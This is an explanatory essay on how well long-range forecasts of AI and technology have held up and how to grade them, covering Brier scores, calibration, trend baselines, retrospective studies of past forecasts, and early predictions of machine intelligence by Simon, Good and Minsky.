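# Long-range forecasts of AI progress: their track record, technological surprise, and how to state uncertainty for one country through 2030

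## What a long-range forecast of AI claims and how it is graded

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) predict what AI systems will be able to do, what resources will go into building them, or how widely people will use them. Governments and companies use these forecasts to plan power supply, export rules or schooling years ahead. The forecast span is the time between making a forecast and the date it is about. "Long-range" here means a span of about ten years or more. This cutoff is a convention, and there is no agreed definition, according to *Long-range forecasting*, an entry in the EA Forum's online reference work.

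A forecast made in 2026 about one country's AI in 2030 spans only four years, but long-range forecasts still matter to the person making it. Many from past decades have come due, so a reader can compare them with what happened and see how far off informed people were, though checking them properly is harder than it sounds.

### Capability, inputs and use

Capability is what AI systems can do. The oldest way to forecast it is to predict when an AI system will first reach a milestone, a defined task such as beating the best human player at a board game. Another way is to predict a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems with a rule for grading the answers. Since hundreds of systems exist at any time, most capability forecasts concern the frontier, the best performance by any system at a given date, either in the world or in one country.

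Individual benchmarks are useful only for a short time, because once the best systems score close to 100%, the scores no longer show which is better. Two measures are designed to avoid this problem. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reports a task horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. At that probability, a horizon of two hours means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the model itself takes. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on the field, combines results from many benchmarks into a single score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), so that models tested on different benchmarks can be compared.

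Inputs are the chips, money, skilled people and computing power ("compute") that developers put into AI. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Use covers what happens after a model exists, such as the share of firms that adopt it or its effect on output and wages.

Someone forecasting chip supply, model capability and adoption can be right about one and wrong about another. Suppose she correctly predicts how many advanced chips Chinese companies will own in 2030. Chinese models could still be better than she expected if engineers get more from each chip, and Chinese factories could still be slow to adopt those models. A grader who reads "China will catch up in AI by 2030" has to know which of the three the forecaster meant before checking the claim against data.

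### Wording, outcomes and confidence

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser studied past forecasting exercises to learn how accurate long-range forecasts tend to be. His employer, the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), wanted to know how far it should rely on such forecasts. He learned little, because the old forecasts were often too vague to judge, had outcomes nobody could find, lacked probabilities, or had no simple method to compare them with. Even where those problems did not arise, he found weak incentives for accuracy, study designs that could not show why some forecasts did better, and doubtful relevance to his employer's decisions.

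Several of these obstacles arise at specific steps in grading. The grader finds the forecast's original wording, settles what its terms mean, finds data on the outcome, identifies the confidence the forecaster stated, computes a score, and compares it with the score of a simple rule.

The original wording of a forecast matters because people change forecasts when they repeat them, and leaving out an "at least" or a condition can reverse the verdict. Muehlhauser took his examples from a spreadsheet attached to a retrospective study of technology forecasts, which he had commissioned, and he warns in Open Philanthropy's footnotes that some of the examples are slight paraphrases.

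The terms of a forecast can also be ambiguous. In 1964 forecasters expected a "central data storage facility" with "wide access" to be in use for information retrieval some time between 1971 and 1991. The internet, which grew steadily from the late 1960s, is something of the kind. But Muehlhauser points out that wide access could mean access by thousands, millions or billions of people, and each reading makes the forecast come true in a different decade. One could also object that the internet is neither central nor a facility. The wording doesn't settle whether the forecast was a hit or a miss, so the grade depends on how strict the grader is.

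Another forecast from the same year, closer to AI, was that by 2000 automation would have advanced from menial robot services to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Muehlhauser asks whether a machine that did well only on IQ tests would count, or one that could beat people at chess. A present-day forecast of "human-level AI" is ambiguous in the same way if the forecaster does not list the tasks, the human comparison group and the test conditions.

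A vague forecast can still be graded if every reasonable reading gives the same answer. A forecaster can also make a vague forecast precise in advance through what Open Philanthropy calls the "human judge" approach. The forecaster writes down the intention, names a judge or a panel, and forecasts what the judge will decide. Muehlhauser's example is a question on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, about whether two groups would produce "fairly convincing evidence" of a new low-energy nuclear reaction by the end of 2018. The question named two people to settle it and three physicists to vote if the two disagreed. With this method, the forecaster has to predict the judges' decisions as well as the event, including the chance that a judge will be unwilling or unable to rule. It can also take a lot of people's time.

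Grading a precise forecast still requires outcome data, which can be missing or inconsistent. Someone predicted in 1967 that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and older by 2000. The study that Muehlhauser commissioned found two sources for the actual figure, but they disagreed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and older. Another forecast, made in 1980, was that 400 cities would have more than a million inhabitants by 2000. The sources covered other years, so the graders had to estimate the figure for 2000 from the trend. These problems are worse for long-range forecasts, because an agency may stop measuring something before the forecast comes due. AI forecasts are highly vulnerable to these problems because benchmarks go out of use within a few years and companies need not publish how much compute they used.

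Graders fail to recover a forecast's confidence more often than any other part of it. A forecaster who put 50% on each of her predictions should have expected half of them to come true, but if she had put 90% on each and half came true, she was badly overconfident. In the long-range exercises that Muehlhauser examined, forecasters often gave no degree of confidence, and those who did tended to write "possibly" or "likely", which different readers take to mean very different probabilities. The data storage forecast also gave a range of years, 1971 to 1991, with no indication of how likely the event was to fall within it.

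### The Brier score and the baseline

Once a grader has probabilities and outcomes, the usual score is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the two:

$$\text{Brier score}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of forecasts, $p_i$ is the probability the forecaster gave event $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, someone who is certain and wrong every time scores 1, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

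The table shows three invented forecasts about one country, one each for capability, inputs and use. The last two columns give the probabilities that a simple rule of continuing the past trend would have produced for the same events, and the squared differences for that rule.

| Event by the stated date | Forecaster | Outcome | Squared difference | Trend rule | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
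| Its best model reaches a set benchmark score | 90% | happened | 0.01 | 80% | 0.04 |
| Its yearly chip output doubles | 60% | did not happen | 0.36 | 30% | 0.09 |
| Half of its firms use AI | 20% | did not happen | 0.04 | 10% | 0.01 |
| Mean (Brier score) | | | 0.137 | | 0.047 |

The forecaster scored much better than 0.25, the score for answering 50% to every question, and on two of the three questions she gave more than half the probability to the outcome that occurred. The trend rule still scored much better than she did. Nearly all of her penalty comes from the chips question. Because the formula squares the differences, more confidence there would have raised her score sharply. If she had said 90% instead of 60%, it would have been 0.287, which is worse than 0.25.

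Squaring the difference between probability and outcome also gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability $p$ but reports $q$. Her expected score is $p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2$. Its derivative with respect to $q$ is $2(q-p)$, which is zero at $q=p$, so she does best by reporting $p$. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule. Without the square, a forecaster who believes 70% would get the best expected score by claiming 100%. Muehlhauser found that some studies whose organisers planned to check the forecasts had used a rule that did not reliably reward honest probabilities.

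A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the events to which she gives a 70% chance happen. This is different from having a good Brier score. Measuring calibration takes many forecasts, grouped by stated probability. Well-calibrated forecasts can also be uninformative. In Muehlhauser's example, a person who gives a fair coin a 50% chance of heads will be perfectly calibrated but will have told nobody anything. For that reason the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who ran the best-known long study of expert political forecasts, also reported a score for discrimination, meaning how well a forecaster's probabilities separate the events that happened from those that did not. On his scales, as Open Philanthropy explains them, a calibration score of 0.01 corresponds to an average gap of about 10 percentage points between probabilities and frequencies, and 0.04 to a gap of 20 points.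 A discrimination score of 0.01 means that the forecasters predicted about 6% of the variation in outcomes.

The coin also shows why a grade needs a baseline forecast, a simple rule that the forecaster must beat to show skill. People who forecast sports or the weather may have better Brier scores than people who forecast rare disasters only because their questions are easier. A grader can gauge how hard the questions were by putting them to a naive method, such as a straight-line continuation of the past trend or a poll of broadly educated people. The poll has to date from the time of the original forecast, and usually no such poll exists. Tetlock instead compared his experts with a "dart-throwing chimp" that picks answers at random. He could calculate how often it would be right because each question had a fixed set of answers that covered every possibility. With two answers it would be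 right half the time, and with three, a third of the time. Long-range exercises have rarely offered fixed answers, but where a long series of measurements exists, a grader can build the trend baseline decades later.

### A precise forecast from 1972

Carbon dioxide has such a series. Muehlhauser's list of forecasts precise enough to judge includes one from 1972 that the CO2 concentration would reach 380 parts per million (ppm) by 2000. It makes a better grading exercise than most AI forecasts of its age because it gives a number and a date, and measurements exist to check it against.

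The wording almost exactly matches a figure caption in the Club of Rome's *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book by Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and two co-authors, so the caption is very probably the source. The number there rests on calculations of how carbon dioxide moves between air, living things and oceans. The caption credits a paper that Lester Machta gave at a symposium in Sweden in August 1971, so the forecast is older than the book. The caption also puts the rise at the time at about 1.5 ppm a year, which gives the grader the forecasters' own baseline, but it attaches no probability to the forecast. Elsewhere in the book, Meadows and colleagues warn that their graphs "are not exact predictions", but that warning is about the runs of their computer model of the world economy and does not apply to a separate calculation with a number and a year.

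"The CO2 concentration" could mean a world average or the measurement at Mauna Loa, the Hawaiian observatory whose data the caption cites. For 1999, the IPCC's *The Carbon Cycle and Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide*, a chapter by the United Nations' climate panel, gives an atmospheric level of 367 ppm, while the Mauna Loa mean is 368.54 ppm. Mauna Loa is the natural interpretation, and the difference of about 1.5 ppm is too small to matter here.

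The outcome comes from the NOAA (2024) table of yearly mean carbon dioxide levels at Mauna Loa, kept by the United States' National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. The mean for 2000 was 369.71 ppm, with an uncertainty of 0.12 ppm. This series is about as good as outcome data get, but NOAA sometimes revises earlier years, and some months of readings come from a different mountain because a volcanic eruption stopped the measurements at Mauna Loa in November 2022.

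How good the forecast looks depends on how it is graded. Its level for 2000 was 10.3 ppm too high, an error of 2.8%, which most people would call excellent for a span of 28 years. But the concentration was already 327.46 ppm in 1972, when the book came out, so almost nine tenths of the level in 2000 was known without a forecast. Machta's calculation added the rise from 1972, which it implied would be 52.5 ppm. The actual rise was 42.3 ppm, so the forecast rise was 24% too large. The yearly mean was 379.98 ppm in 2005 and 382.09 in 2006, so the concentration reached 380 ppm five to six years later than forecast. Graded as a yes-or-no question, the forecast was wrong, because the concentration did not reach 380 ppm by 2000.

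All of these grades are arithmetically correct. Grading the rise is fairest because it leaves out what the forecaster already knew, but the result depends on the starting point. Measured from the pre-industrial level, which the IPCC puts at 280 ppm, the forecast rise was only about 11% too large. The right starting point is the date of the forecast, and a grader should state this before looking at the result. A fixed rule applied without thought can also mislead. The study Muehlhauser commissioned treated every forecast as a claim that something would first happen in about a certain year. According to Open Philanthropy, this let the graders define "approximately correct" but led to counterintuitive judgements in many cases.

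The caption gives no probability, so the forecast can't be given a Brier score. With the same calculation and outcome, Machta would have scored 0.81 if he had put 90% on reaching 380 ppm by 2000, and 0.09 if he had put 30% on it.

That leaves the baseline, and here the verdict swings most. Each rule in the table starts from the 1972 mean and runs to 2000.

| Rule | CO2 in 2000 (ppm) | Error (ppm) |
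|---|---|---|
| The 1972 forecast | 380.0 | 10.3 too high |
| No change from 1972 | 327.5 | 42.3 too low |
| Growth of 0.2% a year, compounded | 346.3 | 23.4 too low |
| Average yearly rise of 1959–1972 | 352.2 | 17.5 too low |
| 1.5 ppm a year | 369.5 | 0.3 too low |

The forecast is far more accurate than assuming no change. It is also more accurate than extending the average rise since 1959, or the growth rate of about 0.2% a year that Meadows and colleagues mention in the main text of the Club of Rome book. But the forecast, which came from a model of the oceans, is far less accurate than a straight line rising at the 1.5 ppm a year printed in its own caption.

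The straight-line forecast of 1.5 ppm a year was lucky, however. NOAA's *Trends in CO2, CH4, N2O, SF6* puts the yearly growth at Mauna Loa at 1.35 ppm for 1969, 1.00 for 1970 and 0.80 for 1971, an average of about 1.05. The 1.5 ppm figure therefore overstated the recent rise, but it happened to match the average of the next 28 years almost exactly. Machta expected the rise to speed up, and it did, but by less than he thought. Whether his forecast showed skill depends on which past years the straight line extends. It looks better beside another estimate from the period. Common Dreams (2014), a news site, quotes a paper from four decades earlier in which a scientist named Sawyer reports an estimate by Bolin of about 400 ppm by 2000, which overstated the rise from 1972 by some 72%.

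For quantities that multiply, as training compute has done, the gap between the measures is far wider and runs the other way. Suppose a forecaster expects compute to grow fourfold every year for ten years, but it grows threefold. She expects a factor of about 1,050,000 and the outcome is about 59,000, so her level is almost eighteen times too high. On a logarithmic scale, where equal steps stand for equal multiples, her growth rate was 26% too large, about the same error as in the carbon dioxide forecast. If the threefold growth continues, compute will reach the level she predicted about two and a half years late. Unless the measure is chosen in advance, a critic will quote the factor of eighteen and a defender will quote the two and a half years.

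### Incentives, causes and relevance

Muehlhauser's remaining obstacles concern what we can infer from the grades. One is that the forecasters may not have been trying very hard. As far as he could tell, nobody connected with even the most high-profile long-range studies ever went back to check them, and few exercises had several people or methods compete on the same questions. A poor record under those conditions might come from carelessness or from an unpredictable future, and we can't tell which from the grades alone.

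Causes are even harder to establish. If a group that extrapolated trends scored better than a panel of experts, the method might be the reason, but the group might also have had easier questions, more time or more practice. A trial that randomly assigned people to methods would separate these explanations. Muehlhauser found very few studies designed to allow confident conclusions about causes.

He considers Tetlock's two large projects the closest thing to sound evidence, though both mostly cover short spans. In one of them, a forecasting tournament called the Good Judgment Project, most questions closed within one to six months. On the longest questions, about 375 days before closing, ordinary participants were roughly no better than chance at picking the more likely side. The tournament's top performers, called "superforecasters", did substantially better than chance and were about as accurate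 as they were at 125 days. Open Philanthropy treats this as compatible with a slow decline in their accuracy over longer spans, but that is an extrapolation from one year to many.

Tetlock's earlier project, *Expert Political Judgment*, included forecasts of up to 25 years, but few of the ten-year ones had come due when he published in 2005. People often cite the book for the claim that expert accuracy falls toward chance five years out. Muehlhauser agrees that accuracy fell toward chance, but says the difference between short-range and long-range forecasts was smaller than he had expected. Tetlock and colleagues published further results on the longer-range forecasts in 2023.

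How far these findings apply to other subjects is a matter of judgement. Tetlock chose his questions carefully so that each had a clear answer and past frequencies to start from. Muehlhauser's colleagues wrote theirs quickly, often imprecisely, and sometimes about events that had never happened. But some of their grants depended on stable long-run trends, which may be easier to predict than an election two terms away. Muehlhauser says he is unsure which set of questions is harder.

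A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *How feasible is long-range forecasting* thinks the question is too general, because long-range forecasting is trivially possible in some cases and trivially impossible in others. The commenter argues that anyone who wants to show it can work at all should start with the easiest case and the best forecaster. This seems right, though it doesn't answer Muehlhauser's complaints about the evidence. It also means that a single hit rate for "AI forecasts" would not be very informative. Someone forecasting training compute can start from a series of past values, as Machta could with carbon dioxide, but there is no such series for forecasting the first machine to do something no machine has done. These two kinds of forecast should therefore be graded separately.

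## Forecasts made before 2016

Researchers have checked how many forecasts came true in several large collections of long-range technology forecasts. The hit rates range from 14% to 76%, but the researchers used such different grading rules that readers need to know the rules to interpret the rates.

### Retrospective studies of technology forecasts

The 14% figure comes from a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) describes the study's method. Each forecast named the year of a technology event, and it succeeded if the event happened within 30% of the forecast span on either side of that year. A ten-year forecast for 2000 therefore succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. About 38–39% of forecasts with spans of up to ten years succeeded, compared with 14% of those with longer spans.

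Kott and Perconti reported an average score of 76% for 81 statements about military technology in 2020. The statements came from five sources written between 1991 and 2000, one of them a novel, and were graded by ten senior technologists who worked for the US Army. A statement counted as true if, by 2020, anyone in a technologically developed country had a version of the system it described that had passed its tests, was selling one, or was using one even experimentally. The graders could give partial credit, such as 0.5 for a half-true statement.

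This is far more lenient than the 30% rule. There is a deadline but no earliest date, so a weapon that arrived 15 years too soon counts as a success. Some of the statements also contradict each other. One author wrote that laser weapons would not be available on ground or air platforms, while two others expected an aircraft with a laser that could destroy another aircraft. A set that includes both is almost certain to contain a correct forecast. However, Kott and Perconti removed the forecasters' caveats and graded what remained as flat predictions, which probably lowered the forecasters' scores. Their paper came out in 2018, so they were also judging forecasts for 2020 two years early. Kott and Perconti worry most that they did not count technologies that arrived without a forecast, so a forecaster who missed an important weapon altogether was not penalized.

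*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), the study that Muehlhauser commissioned, returned to the 30% rule. It covered 435 forecasts with spans of ten years or more, from 16 documents on subjects as different as farming and space travel, and 152 of the forecasts (35%) succeeded. For technology alone the rate was 37%, more than double the long-range rate in the 2013 study, which Mullins also co-wrote. The choice of documents most likely explains the difference. Among documents that supplied at least 25 forecasts, success rates ranged from 16% to 68%.

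Mullins found that about a third of the forecasts succeeded at ten years, at 11 to 20 years and at more than 20. The window for success widens with the span, from three years either side at ten years to nine either side at thirty. Under this rule, a steady success rate is what one would expect if errors, measured in years, grow in proportion to the span, so it doesn't show that people forecast thirty years ahead as accurately as ten.

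### Subjects, methods and experts

A forecast's subject made a clearer difference to its accuracy. Albright (2002) assessed 100 predictions for the year 2000 from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. Muehlhauser (2016) explains in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* that eight experts rated each prediction on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What?", and a prediction passed if its average rating was "Okay" or better. About 45% passed. The pass rate was about 80% in computers and communications and below about 50% in every other field.

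Albright's explanation is that by 1967 computing and communications equipment had been getting better and cheaper for long enough that a forecaster could extend the trend. Kott and Perconti found a similar gap thirty years later. Statements about sensing, communication, computing and command averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large (p = 0.0044, or 0.035 if half-true statements count as failures), but Kott and Perconti consider the reasons far from obvious.

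In Mullins's sample, forecasts that extended numerical trends succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 30% for scenarios and games and 16% for expert opinion. However, the numerical forecasts came from only three documents, whose success rates were 68%, 43% and 20%. With so few documents, it is hard to tell whether the method explains the higher success rate.

AI is an information technology, but the success of earlier information technology forecasts may not carry over to forecasts of general intelligence. Two of the best-rated predictions in Albright's study, pervasive business use of computers and direct satellite broadcasts to homes, extended technology that already worked in 1967, whereas a machine with general intelligence had no working predecessor.

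Kahn and Wiener's 45% accuracy also fell well short of their stated confidence. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the predictions. Muehlhauser considers whether they meant something weaker, but thinks a second list in the book shows that they did not. It contains 25 "less likely" possibilities, which they describe as even-money bets "give or take a factor of five". Odds of five to one correspond to a probability of 83%, so they must have thought the predictions on the main list were more likely than that. If they had assigned 90% to each of the 100 predictions, their Brier score would have been 0.45, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by assigning 50% to each.

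Experts did worst of all the larger groups in Mullins's study. In the final sample, 10 of 58 expert forecasts succeeded (17%), while Mullins estimates that an uninformed guess would succeed 21% of the time. Mullins still concludes that every method beats guessing, but this does not follow for expert opinion. Mullins assumed at the start that experts do at least as well as guessing, then tested whether the data ruled this out. The data did not rule this out, but with so small a sample, that is not evidence that experts did better. Nearly all of the expert forecasts come from a 1964 RAND Corporation report, which also contains the vague predictions of a central data storage facility and high-IQ machines. The 21% baseline is also doubtful, since it assumes that dates fall at random within a 59-year period, and Open Philanthropy does not find it convincing.

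Coin flips give a firmer baseline when forecasts are yes-or-no claims. Kott and Perconti cite a 1981 exercise on mental health care in which forecasters predicted that nine scenarios would happen and nine would not. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 predictions were right. Someone flipping a coin would do at least that well about one time in twenty.

The best evidence on whether expertise helps with long-range forecasting comes from politics. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) examines probabilities that forecasters gave in 1988 and 1997 for spans of 5, 10 and 25 years. The forecasts covered two things that seldom change, national borders and which countries have nuclear weapons. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy also fell faster over longer spans on topics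 where specialists had no advantage at shorter spans.

The forecasters gave probabilities, so they have no hit rate. One of their scores is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a random case where the change happened than to a random case where it didn't. A related article, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023), explains that a perfect forecaster scores 1 and someone who guesses scores 0.5. On nuclear weapons, the specialists were ahead at every threshold, so a government would have done better with their forecasts whether it acted on anything above 10% or waited for 60%. This result is fragile, however, because such events are rare. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that the specialists' lead would have grown if Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon before 2022, and that a nuclear war in the same period would have erased it.

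### Lenient and strict grading of futurists

People disagree about whether a hit rate near 50% is good. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, argued in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* that it is respectable for predictions that were not obvious. He had asked the firm Arb Research to grade predictions from the non-fiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they were famous for entertaining fiction, so that he would not be selecting people famous for having been right. The predictions Arb graded came from about a third of the three writers' non-fiction.

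The table gives the results for predictions with spans of 30 years or more. Karnofsky's hit rate leaves out the predictions that Arb called ambiguous or near misses. The last column gives the hit rate if all those predictions count as wrong.

| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous or near miss | Karnofsky's hit rate | Hit rate if the rest count as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
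| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

A strict grader would leave out the ambiguous predictions but count near misses as misses, so the strict rate lies between the last two columns. Such a grader would also refuse to score a statement that something "may well" happen, because no outcome could prove it wrong. The dates would be another concern, because most of the predictions had none and Arb usually assigned them the average time span of the same writer's dated predictions. Asimov got five right and one wrong among his difficult predictions about technology with a definite date, which is impressive, but six predictions are too few to establish how accurate he was.

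The choice of grading rule matters more for Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for bold predictions about computers. Karnofsky cites an assessment of the predictions Kurzweil made in 1999 about 2019. Graders marked 52% of them plainly false, and the false and weakly false predictions together outnumbered the true and weakly true ones by almost three to one. His predictions for 2009 had split about evenly between the two groups. Karnofsky rates the whole record between "mediocre" and "fine". Someone who credits only predictions that are true as written would also reject the weakly true ones and call the record poor.

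Karnofsky deliberately ignored how confident the writers were because he wanted to know whether thoughtful people can make interesting predictions with a fair chance of coming true. He thinks past forecasters could, even though they were overconfident. His lenient rule seems reasonable for deciding whether a prediction deserves attention, but a planner who has to assign it a probability needs the strict rule.

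### Early forecasts of machine intelligence

Computer scientists began to predict human-level AI almost as soon as the field existed. Herbert Simon, one of its founders, predicted in a 1957 talk that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion and would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value (quoted in Muehlhauser, *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, 2016).

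The chess prediction came true thirty years late, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in May 1997. Deep Blue never held the title, so a very strict grader could say the prediction has still not come true, but few people would. The music prediction can't be settled because Simon did not say which critics he meant or how many. It could require one favourable review or general acclaim.

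Chess mattered to these researchers because they thought it was central to intelligence. Muehlhauser quotes a 1983 history by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, who recall that the first generation expected the principles behind great chess to apply to everything else. Deep Blue played champion chess and could do almost nothing else. So a forecaster who correctly dated the chess milestone could still have been badly wrong about what would follow.

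The mathematician and former codebreaker I. J. Good made several forecasts, so his dates can be compared with one another as well as with events.

| Year of forecast | What Good expected | When |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A "really useful artificial brain", if anyone built one within 100 years | 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1.5, so about 1972 to 1989 |
| 1962 | A machine that would set off explosive progress in science | 1978 |
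| 1965 | An "ultraintelligent machine", far better than any person at every intellectual activity | More probable than not before the end of the century |
| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | About 1994, give or take 10 years |

In the eight years between 1962 and 1970, Good moved his predicted date sixteen years later. No ultraintelligent machine had appeared by 2004, the end of his last range. The 1959 forecast is harder to grade, since someone could call the language models of the 2020s really useful artificial brains, but even those arrived more than thirty years later than he predicted. Good gave ranges, which few of his contemporaries did, but they were much too narrow. His 1962 cost estimate allowed for a factor of ten in either direction, from about $50 million to $5 billion, but in the same passage he gave a single year for the date.

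Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, wrote in 1961 that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within the lifetimes of people then living. Because he wrote "may," no outcome could prove this forecast wrong. In 1967 he made a more definite forecast that within a generation, few areas of intellect would remain beyond machines and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved. This forecast was wrong if a generation means 25 or 30 years.

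Others who looked at the same research were not convinced. At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky and his colleague John McCarthy tried to persuade John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs and called himself no expert on computers. Pierce responded to Minsky's predictions by asking how long he would have to wait and whether he would live to see them. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, thought that tasks like pattern recognition and translation might need a new kind of computer. In 1963 he wrote that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a critique in 1965 that Muehlhauser judges largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. Muehlhauser guesses that he would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce if he had spent more than 40 hours on the subject at the time, but might have believed the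 optimists if he had spent fewer than 15. He admits that nobody can know this in hindsight.

The earliest known survey of the field suggests that Simon, Good and Minsky were more optimistic than most of their colleagues. Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, reported in 1973 on a survey from the year before, which asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence when they expected computers with adult human-level intelligence. Within 20 years was the answer of 27%, while 32% said 20 to 50 years and 42% said more than 50 (the total exceeds 100% because of rounding).

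The first group had been proved wrong by 1992. The second had until 2022, and few graders would say that the systems of that year had reached "adult human level" in general, although that depends on what the phrase means. So the most common answer was also the best one, but it was easy to get right because it had no end date. The survey's organisers don't seem to have asked anyone how confident they were. The survey also came late in the period of optimism. The US government had already cut off funding for machine translation after a damning report in 1966, and a survey in 1960 might have produced different results.

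Japan's Fifth Generation project, announced in 1981, was a ten-year plan to build computers that would reason, converse in ordinary language and translate. This was a target, and governments have reasons to set targets they don't expect to reach, as they do with national AI plans today. By the time the main project ended in 1992, its engineers had built prototype parallel computers and software for logic programming, a way of computing by drawing inferences from stated facts. They had not built the machines the planners described, and the computer industry did not adopt their designs.

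Even so, other governments and companies responded to the plan long before its results were known. American companies formed a research consortium, and Britain restored much of the AI funding it had cut in the 1970s. Meanwhile, expert systems did well. These were a more modest kind of AI that copied a specialist's decisions on one narrow task, and by 1986 they were saving the computer maker DEC an estimated $40 million a year.

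### Distortions in the popular record

In 1960, Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do". This is his most quoted line, and it usually appears alone, as a failed forecast of human-level AI. Muehlhauser quoted the surrounding paragraph, in which Simon predicted what jobs people would have in 1980. Simon expected people to keep the advantage in rough manual work, some equipment operation, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face services.

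In context, Simon was making an argument about comparative advantage, the economic principle that people and machines will each do the work in which they are relatively most productive. Under that principle, people can keep jobs that machines are also able to do. It is therefore unfair to quote the line as a prediction that machines would do everything better and more cheaply than people. But Simon did say that machines would be technically capable of any work by 1980, and that was wrong by a wide margin.

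The most extreme forecast quoted in this period may be fabricated. In a 1970 *Life* magazine article by Brad Darrach, Minsky is quoted as predicting a machine with average human intelligence "in from three to eight years". According to the histories that Muehlhauser consulted, Minsky vehemently denied this at the time and wrote a long rebuttal. He later called the quotation made up. The article also contains many errors. It misspells the name of the robot it is about, calls Alan Turing "Ronald", and says the robot could roam the moon for months, although by a later account it could barely navigate a straight corridor.

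Minsky's own account of what he had believed is not much more reliable. He recalled sharing McCarthy's view that an intelligent machine would take between four and four hundred years, but the earliest source Muehlhauser found for Minsky saying so dates from 1981. The earliest he found for McCarthy saying something similar dates from 1977, when the optimism had already faded. A range that wide is also nearly impossible to get wrong and useless for planning. Minsky's 1967 book is better evidence of what he thought, and it is optimistic.

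Muehlhauser thinks the expert systems boom of the 1980s was mostly about commercial programs for narrow tasks, although writers often describe it, with similar exaggeration, as a second wave of failed promises about human-level AI. He also thinks many senior researchers were trying to temper the excitement. They introduced the phrase "AI winter" at a panel in 1984 to warn what would happen if expectations rose too high. The collection of predictions he examined contains only three forecasts of human-level AI from between 1971 and 1992, all made by extrapolating computer power towards an estimate of the brain's.

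That collection holds 65 individual forecasts, and Muehlhauser found that about 70% of them came from just three groups. Five were by the earliest AI scientists, 18 by a close-knit set of futurists who had met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 by people whom Alexander Kruel had interviewed in 2011 and 2012. (Muehlhauser gives the number of others as 29, which must be a mistake for 19.) Contractors working with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, assembled the original version. MIRI also created the website that published most of Kruel's interviews, and one of the 1990s futurists co-founded MIRI. The contractors had collected the forecasts that were easiest for them to find, and Muehlhauser suspects that people with contacts in machine learning would have collected a rather different set.

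This matters for the best-known analysis of such predictions, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), because it used an earlier version of the collection. Armstrong and Sotala found 95 predictions that gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction, and experts' dates looked much like non-experts'. They concluded that the experts showed little sign of knowing more than anyone else about when it would come.

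Armstrong and Sotala's conclusion may well be right, but their data are weak evidence for it. Friends who discuss the same arguments for years tend to give similar dates, and counting them separately makes the pattern look stronger than it is. People who expected nothing soon also had less reason to publish a date. Muehlhauser found that the great majority of early AI papers give no date, so any collection of published dates probably leans towards the optimists. He also often found discrepancies between original sources and later reports of them, and the contractors who compiled the collection had worked without the originals for much of it. Many of the predicted dates were still in the future in 2012, so Armstrong and Sotala could show that the predictions disagreed but could not yet say which of those later dates were wrong.

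### Forecasts that were too slow

Nearly all the familiar stories are about people who expected too much too soon, and that was the more common mistake in early AI. Mullins found no bias in either direction for long-range forecasts in general. Among the expert forecasts, the 19 events with a known date happened about six years earlier than predicted on average. This average overstates the experts' tendency to predict events too late, because it leaves out events that never happened. The RAND report also predicted a few things that seemed to exist already, such as a light rocket weapon for soldiers (the bazooka had been in use since 1942).

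Shannon wrote in 1963 that prophecies tend to be too cautious for two reasons. People extend the past in a straight line while technology tends to grow exponentially, and they can't foresee sudden changes of direction, so they predict faster trains and miss the aeroplane. A forecaster can correct the first mistake by plotting the trend on a logarithmic scale, but this doesn't help with the second, because a sudden change of direction has no earlier trend to plot.

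In 1997, shortly after Deep Blue's victory, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might be a hundred years, maybe longer, before a computer beat people at the board game Go. Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, in March 2016. Hut was not an AI researcher, and people remember his remark, like Simon's, because it was so far off.

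## The 2016 survey of AI researchers, ten years later

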